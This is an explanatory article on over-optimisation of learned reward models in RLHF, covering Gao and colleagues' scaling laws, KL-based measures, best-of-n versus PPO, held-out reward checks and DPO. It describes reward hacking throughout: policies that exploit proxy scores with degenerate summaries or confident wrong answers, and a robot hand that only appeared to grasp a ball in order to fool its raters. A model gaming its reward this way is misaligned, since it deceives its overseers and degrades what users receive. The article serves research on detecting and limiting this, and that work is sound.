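# Over-optimisation of a learned reward model: why true reward rises and then falls

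## What over-optimisation of a reward model is

Over-optimisation of a reward model is a failure of a common method for training language models. Developers collect human judgements about which outputs are better, fit a model that turns those judgements into a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The outputs improve up to a point, after which the score keeps rising but people, or any other evaluator more reliable than the score, find the outputs getting worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the term its usual meaning, which is optimising so hard against a learned model that the true objective suffers.

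The proxy reward is the score being optimised. The gold reward is the stronger evaluator's score, which is not optimised directly. The turning point is the amount of optimisation at which gold reward peaks. Over-optimisation is optimisation beyond that point, where further gains in proxy reward lower gold reward.

### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that has already learned to continue text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as assigning a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Writing answers for it to imitate is slow, and qualities like politeness or tone rarely have one correct example to copy. Choosing between two answers is much easier, so annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement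 Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives a typical case in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One named Jacob Zuma, and the annotator preferred the other's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that offices change hands.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each output y for a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

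P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model.

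As Liu and colleagues point out, this formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change the result, so the zero point is a convention, and proxy reward and gold reward must be put on the same scale before they can be compared. The proxy-gold gap is the difference that remains between them on that scale.

### Two ways of optimising, and a measure of drift

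Optimisation starts from a reference policy, usually a model trained to imitate good answers. The simplest way to raise the proxy reward is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeatedly has the model generate outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because a policy that moves far from it may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without giving better answers.

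The standard measure of distance for the penalty is KL divergence. For an optimised policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and gives an example in which the new policy draws from the old one until an output lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the log of that set's probability under the old policy. One nat corresponds to a set containing 37% of the old policy's outputs, and ten nats to a set containing about one in 22,000.

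With the penalty included, the quantity to maximise is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how much drift costs. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy π* is optimal because, for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The number 1/β is the strength of the tilt. When it is zero, the reference policy is unchanged, and as it grows, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum.

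Best-of-n has a formula for drift too. Rank all outputs by proxy reward and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference policy lands anywhere in that range with equal probability, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density, log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. For the best of n draws E[log u] is −1/n, so the result is

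KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Drift grows very slowly with effort here: once n is large, ten times as many samples buy only about 2.3 more nats.

The derivation assumes a continuous range of outputs, in which two draws never coincide or tie. The formula is exact under that assumption, but language models have finitely many outputs. Earlier work still used the formula as an equality, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound in the finite case. The true value is below the bound by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. With n = 1,000, every output must have a probability far below one in a million, which is plausible for long answers but clearly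 false for short ones. In the paper's counterexample, there are only two equally likely outputs, so the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

### The whole pattern in three outputs

A model with three possible outputs is enough to show gold reward rising and then falling. Output A is mediocre and common, B is good and fairly common, and C is rare and has a proxy reward that is far too high. Their reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2; their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Tilting the reference policy towards higher proxy reward with increasing strength gives the following results.

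| Strength (1/β) | Probability of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.24, 0.69, 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.63, 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.21, 0.79 | 1.79 | −0.58 | 3.31 |

At first, nearly all the gain comes from moving probability from A to B, and both rewards rise. The true reward peaks just past strength 1.5. After that, A has little probability left to move, probability starts moving from B to C, and by strength 3 the true reward is lower than it was before any optimisation. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would miss the decline.

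Testing the reward model on ordinary outputs would not have given much warning either. Proxy and gold reward correlate at 0.83 under the reference policy but at −0.81 under the policy at strength 3. The correlation changes because the mix of outputs changes, while each output keeps the same proxy and gold rewards. For any tilted policy, the slope of the gold reward with respect to strength equals its covariance with the proxy reward under that policy, so gold reward starts to fall exactly when the correlation becomes negative.

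With best-of-n, gold reward also rises and then falls on these three outputs. It rises from 0.38 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 6, then falls to −0.27 at n = 100, when most batches contain C. The example also shows that the KL formula overestimates the divergence when there are few possible outputs. At n = 6 it gives 0.96 nats, while the true figure is 0.73.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

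The curve looks like overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two by what is being measured. Overfitting is a gap between scores on the same task with different data, whereas in over-optimisation the policy really has become better at earning proxy reward, but proxy reward no longer matches what users want. Testing on new examples can therefore detect overfitting, but an over-optimised policy can score just as well on new prompts, so detecting the problem requires a judge other than the reward model.

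Over-optimisation and overfitting are not entirely separate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, which is reasonable because performance on training data is itself a proxy for performance elsewhere. A reward model can also overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the resulting errors can then affect the policy. Lambert lists this among several possible sources of error and calls it an open question which of them cause the failures that developers see.

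Reward hacking is a wider term than over-optimisation. It covers any behaviour that earns reward in a way the system's designers did not intend, whether the reward comes from a learned model, a hand-written rule or a set of software tests. Over-optimisation refers to the part of the curve where true reward falls. Typical hacks of a reward model include long, confident answers that help nobody and rare tokens repeated because they happen to raise the score. A few such outputs can appear while average quality is still improving, and average quality can also decline without any identifiable hack.

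Behind all of these stands Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for purposes of control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good one as soon as people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms:

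- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the mismatch.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the relation between proxy and goal differs from the one that held in ordinary cases.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy bringing about the goal, so intervening on the proxy may leave the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: other agents game the proxy.

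*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It compares the shift from regressional to extremal with the shift from interpolation to extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Output C is mostly an example of the extremal kind. Real reward models may not work the same way, but selection on well-behaved noise cannot fully explain over-optimisation, since by itself it would slow the growth of gold reward without ever reversing it.

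### An early sighting in summarisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported this pattern in human ratings. The team, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words). They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, fitted reward models to them, and optimised policies with PPO and a KL penalty. The method mostly worked. Raters preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

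The team also tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier reward model, also with 1.3 billion parameters, using different values of the KL penalty coefficient β, and had raters compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences became anti-correlated with its predictions, as the lower half of the table above shows. In three of these policies, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five.

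The published samples of over-optimised text come from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, far higher than best-of-n could reach. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a profane, misspelt plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used almost the same words. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, as the team noted, which suggests that the reward model's scores still tracked content but no longer reflected the quality of the style.

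The raters were probably not much at fault. On a shared set of comparisons they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even with the finished 6.7-billion-parameter models, the reward model showed a milder weakening, matching raters' choices on 69.7% of pairs written by the imitation-trained model and 62.3% of pairs written by the optimised policy. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart, and agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%.

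Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, or about 6.6 nats by the formula. They compared reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they optimised for ROUGE. So a proxy does not have to be a neural network to be over-optimised, and a learned proxy can be optimised considerably further than a crude one before quality falls.

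These results all come from one task, and the steepest decline came from a single early reward model. Each additional point on such a curve requires paying people for another batch of comparisons. Because of this expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a larger reward model.

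## Measuring the curve with a stand-in for human judgement

Estimating a single win rate to a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 human comparisons, and a curve needs many such estimates. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these comparisons by using a large reward model's scores as the definition of a good output. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model, where people would ordinarily supply the labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score was the gold reward and the smaller model's score was the proxy reward. Scoring another output takes very little compute, so the team could measure gold reward along the whole curve, including past its peak.

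### The set-up

Most of the experimental setup came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The prompts were instructions of many kinds. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on human comparisons. Each reference policy was a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments, trained for two passes over demonstrations written by people.

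To make training data, the team had the policy produce two answers to a prompt and recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and left out two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They then optimised policies against the proxies with best-of-n or PPO. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because in their trials the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

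These labels are cleaner than any that human annotators produce, because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as better, however small its lead. The team also tried drawing the labels at random, so that close pairs sometimes went the other way, but this gave noisier results. The over-optimisation that the experiment measured therefore comes entirely from what a smaller model failed to learn from 90,000 correct labels, and not from annotators' mistakes.

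### Putting the scores on one scale

To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on the reference policy's outputs, so every curve starts at 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, a step they later judged unnecessary. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average.

The proxy scores also needed rescaling, because the training labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that leads another by 0.1 in gold reward should win about 52% of the time, but in this data it wins every time. The training loss keeps falling as the predicted chance of the recorded winner approaches 100%, so training exaggerates the differences between scores. To correct this, the team multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant c. They chose the c that brought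 the proxy's predicted probabilities, σ(c × proxy difference), closest to the gold model's graded probabilities, σ(gold difference), on held-out comparisons. They measured closeness by cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that reward-model training uses.

The team made all these adjustments after the experiments had finished. Shifting the scores and multiplying them by a positive number cannot change which of n outputs ranks first, so the best-of-n results would have been the same with or without the adjustments. The team expected little or no difference for PPO, because the training algorithm (Adam) adapts its step size to the scale of the reward.

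### One batch of samples for every n

Measuring average gold reward directly under best-of-n takes many outputs. At n = 1,000, each measurement means drawing 1,000 outputs, keeping the one with the highest proxy reward and recording its gold reward, and the next measurement needs another 1,000. Gao and colleagues used a method that needs fewer outputs, taken from *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The method draws a single batch of N outputs per prompt, where N is at least as large as any n of interest, and ranks them by proxy reward from 1 (lowest) to N.

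Now take every possible subset of n outputs from the batch. The output at rank i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its share of the wins is

w(i) = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the sum of w(i) times the gold reward of the output at rank i. Each subset is a fair draw of n outputs, so the average over all of them is correct in expectation.

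Suppose a batch of four outputs has gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, listed from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate is 0.53. The estimate is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4, so it rises and then falls as n increases.

Because the batch is reused, neighbouring points on the curve share most of their data and tend to err in the same direction, which can make the curve look smoother than the evidence justifies. As n approaches N, the weight also concentrates on a few top-ranked outputs, until at n = N the estimate for a prompt is a single output's gold reward. The estimates therefore have to be averaged over many prompts. The method has nevertheless become standard. Coste and colleagues adopted it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias applied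 it to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies it to 256 per prompt.

*WebGPT* used the method for a different purpose, to predict human preference. Nakano and colleagues scored the winning answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. The predictions matched human preference well up to n = 64, but the team expected them to be too high at large n, because the second model would eventually be over-optimised as well. Gao and colleagues' gold model avoids this problem only because their experiment defines its score as the true reward.

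Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, and treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as its exact value for best-of-n sampling. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is only an upper bound, so the best-of-n coefficients may be slightly off for prompts with very short answers.

### Why the formulas use the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to the reference policy, the change in average reward is roughly proportional to d. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by 1 + εh(y), where h averages to zero under the reference policy. Average reward then changes in proportion to ε, while the KL divergence is about ε²/2 times the average of h², so d is also roughly proportional to ε.

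Bai and colleagues had seen this relation in practice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward-model scores rose roughly in a straight line against √KL, which suggested to them that most of the training stayed in the small-change regime. They also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh proved a result of this kind in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). If rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain cannot grow faster than √KL. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues derive the limit as σ√(2KL), or about 1.41σd. Under those conditions, a straight line in d is the best that any optimiser can do, and an imperfect proxy will make gold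 reward curve below it.

### Two formulas and their turning points

The formulas themselves came from trial and error. Gao and colleagues tried various forms on their curves and settled on these for gold reward R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted α and β separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy's size and training data. If β were zero, gold reward would keep rising in a straight line, so β bends the curve down. They suggest that α reflects losses to selection on noise and that β mostly reflects reward models misjudging unfamiliar outputs. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, and the person who replied conceded that only part of the noise effect separates cleanly.

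R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, so the peak score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the factor α − β log d equals β, so the peak score is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
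|---|---|---|
| Turning point, in d | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back at its starting level, in d | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Illustrative values | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| KL at the turning point | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |

The illustrative values only show how the formulas behave, so comparing the two columns does not show which method is better. With best-of-n, the peak at 6.25 nats corresponds to an n of about 1,400. Gold reward then falls slowly as samples are added. It is still 1.16 at n = 60,000, and would return to 0 at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples per prompt. Whatever the coefficients, gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak with best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can easily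 go that far. With these values it would get there at 148 nats, and the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published were at 250 nats.

The formulas also differ in how much they magnify errors in the coefficients. Lowering β by a tenth moves the turning point from 6.25 to 7.7 nats in the best-of-n example, but from 20 to 35 nats in the reinforcement learning example, where β appears in an exponent. A developer who estimated β from the early part of a PPO run, where the curve has hardly begun to bend, could badly misjudge the turning point.

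The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small d. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit and so does the slope, which would mean that the first tiny step of training buys reward at an unlimited rate. With the illustrative values and gold rewards of unit variance, the formula exceeds the theoretical limit of 1.41d at divergences below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues knew of the flaw and tried two alternatives with a finite slope at the origin:

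- d(α − β log(1 + d)), which starts with slope α but extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have added a third parameter.
- d(α − βd^γ), a power law, which also needs a third parameter. The best fits had small values of γ.

The second result is informative because d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d when γ is small. The power law then becomes approximately d(α − β − βγ log d), which is the logarithmic formula with different constants. The more flexible formula therefore produced nearly the same curve, so the logarithmic formula is a reasonable description over the range where the team had data, but no theory predicted it.

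### How well the formulas predict

Many formulas with two free parameters can fit a smooth hump, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The team had stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula because they chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and found that the formula predicted the new gold scores well. However, this extended the tested range less than the sixtyfold increase in samples suggests, since d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

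The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues also tested it by fitting α and β to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating. But according to the conference version of the paper, they had chosen the formula itself after looking at all the data.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It looks almost linear in d, but for best-of-n it is slightly concave, and a linear fit did not work well. When they fitted the gold formulas to the proxy scores, the extrapolations were too low at high KL. The formulas that worked describe the gold reward, which developers normally can't observe, and not the proxy reward, which they can.

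### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α served for all sizes, so larger proxies helped only by lowering β. The turning point depends exponentially on α/β, so a small drop in β has a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the turning point from 20 to 106 nats and raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

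The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if β falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in proxy size, it must reach zero at some finite size, where the formula no longer has a turning point. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so the experiment could not show what happens beyond that. A proxy close to the gold model in size may also look better than it is. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy nears the gold model's scale. One likely reason is that two large models of the same family make many of the same errors, and shared errors don't show up in the gap between proxy and gold scores.

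More training data raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Repeating the same data barely helped, which suggests the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The team was surprised that larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. This result contradicted some of their other internal findings, and they said it might be an artefact of this set-up.

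The coefficients did not follow a clean law as the amount of data varied. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues looked for one by using the same design on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that peak gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. Their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. If it holds, held-out loss is a useful way to rank reward models, although it does not directly show where gold reward starts to fall for any one of them.

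Policy size mattered less than the team expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a proxy of 12 million, and got similar results with a proxy of 3 billion. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the proxy-gold gap was almost the same too, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The team tentatively explained this by treating RLHF as Bayesian inference that starts from the reference policy, in which a larger policy is just a better model of the human demonstrations. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues called this evidence very preliminary.

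### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

KL divergence gives clean curves for each method alone, but it does not make the two methods comparable. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL. The methods also drift from the reference policy differently. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own outputs, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

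Much of the drift in reinforcement learning may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a reference policy makes ten arbitrary choices of wording in each answer, each between two equally good options. If training happens to fix all ten, the KL divergence rises by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, but neither reward changes. Best-of-n would need about 2,800 samples to reach the same divergence, all of which would come from selecting for proxy reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

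The WebGPT project provides an example with human judges. *WebGPT* reports that the 175-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning stopped at about 12 nats per episode. Best-of-64 amounts to only 3.2 nats, yet OpenAI reported that it did better. OpenAI also pointed out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because best-of-64 could visit many more web pages.

Proxy reward makes a better common scale because both methods are designed to increase it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n on gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked higher. The two methods therefore exploit a reward model somewhat differently, so a turning point that a developer finds with little compute using best-of-n is only a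 rough guide to where gold reward will start to fall under PPO.

In the online discussion, a reader asked whether the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety, would work as well as KL on the horizontal axis. The team had no such plot available. They expected a similar but noisier curve with a poorer fit, because entropy falls roughly steadily during training but fluctuates more than KL. They had chosen KL mainly because earlier work on reinforcement learning used it.

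### The curve is an average

A single prompt doesn't show this regularity. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
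| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Proxy reward never falls, because each larger batch contains the smaller ones. Gold reward rises, drops below zero and then climbs to its highest value at the largest n. The smooth rise and fall appears only when gold reward is averaged over many prompts, so a turning point of 6 nats describes the whole set, and more optimisation may raise or lower gold reward on any one prompt.

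The table also shows that the gold model is an imperfect judge. Best-of-10 found the right answer, a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so in this experiment the pothole counts as the better answer.

### What the stand-in leaves out

The experiment excludes by design any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. They point to a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in earlier work, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The people watching approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. Gao and colleagues separate three gaps between a reward model's score and the real goal: the model may be less valid on outputs unlike its training data, it may fail to capture the training data itself, and the data may fail to reflect what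 people intend. An experiment with a gold model can measure the first two together. They thought the third plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective for an AI system.

All the policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the experiment did not test Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The team warned that its formulas may not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

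The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. Every curve in the paper comes from GPT-3 models and InstructGPT prompts, with mostly default PPO settings, and the team noted that other settings might give other trends. They had seen similar-looking curves in the WebGPT environment. They also worried that the synthetic design might not carry over to human raters, because a proxy and a gold model built in the same way make correlated errors that a proxy and a person may not share.

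## Whether the pattern holds with other evaluators and training methods

A larger reward model can detect errors that come from the proxy's smaller size or limited training data, but not errors that both models make. Both the 70-billion-parameter gold model that Aouad and colleagues used and Gao and colleagues' smaller one have this weakness. The case for a real rise and fall is stronger if the pattern also appears with evaluators built in other ways and policies trained by other methods.

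### A reward model trained on held-out comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. For seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, they optimised policies against a reward model trained on one half and scored the outputs with models trained on the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged in every case, with the held-out score lower. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. When smaller policies were trained against reward models of their own size, the held-out 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually scored their outputs poorly.

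This check needs no new human labels, and it detects errors specific to one half of the data. But a widening gap is weaker evidence than a decline, because the held-out score may still be rising, only more slowly than the other score.

The check also misses any error that reward models learn from both halves of the data. Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive for this reason, and one of their examples shows what such an error might look like. On a question about how US presidential elections work, their reward models strongly preferred an answer that confidently put the number of electors at 270, when there are 538, to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. Anthropic researchers had written the confident answer by hand, so it was probably unlike the training data, but a policy that learned to bluff like this could well raise both scores.

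A single average can also hide problems. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness.

The held-out score falls behind sooner on some datasets than on others. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) applied the same kind of split to best-of-n. The gap appeared only at large n on Anthropic's published comparisons, but was already clear at about four samples on SHP, a set of preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

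### Direct alignment methods, with GPT-4 as judge

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which turns the tilted-policy formula round. If a policy π is the exact optimum for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. DPO puts the remaining term in place of the reward model's score and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, by minimising

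−log σ(β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)))

The policy therefore contains its own implicit reward model. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same bracketed difference but penalise it differently. IPO pulls the difference towards a fixed margin, while SLiC stops increasing the difference once it reaches the margin.

Such a method can over-optimise because the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with three answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, one annotator preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 1% each and puts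 98% on C, which no annotator has seen.

The example uses conflicting labels for simplicity, but the problem can also occur when annotators agree. Training can increase the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by making both answers less likely, but the loser much less likely. The lost probability then goes to other answers. The team trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, although the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

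For language models, Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation task again, with 92,000 human comparisons. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with each method and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the share that the models won served as the gold reward. As the KL divergence increased, this win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves for Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's comparisons.

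With loose KL constraints, runs often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as they drifted further, so the decline began before this stage of training had repeated any comparison. Among models of the same size, the usual training measures (the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons) had no clear relation to the win rate, so they were of little use for predicting the decline.

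The team also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results support the rise and fall in win rate and the choice of d as the scale, but they can't show which formula is right. Each win rate was also measured on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%.

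Length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, since earlier work had found that DPO amplifies annotators' preference for longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. Its win rates improved once they adjusted for length, but the decline remained and may even have become worse. The corrected model also did worse than the standard one at low KL divergence. Policies must therefore have exploited something besides length. Length did matter more in the smaller models, where it explained more of the variation in implicit rewards.

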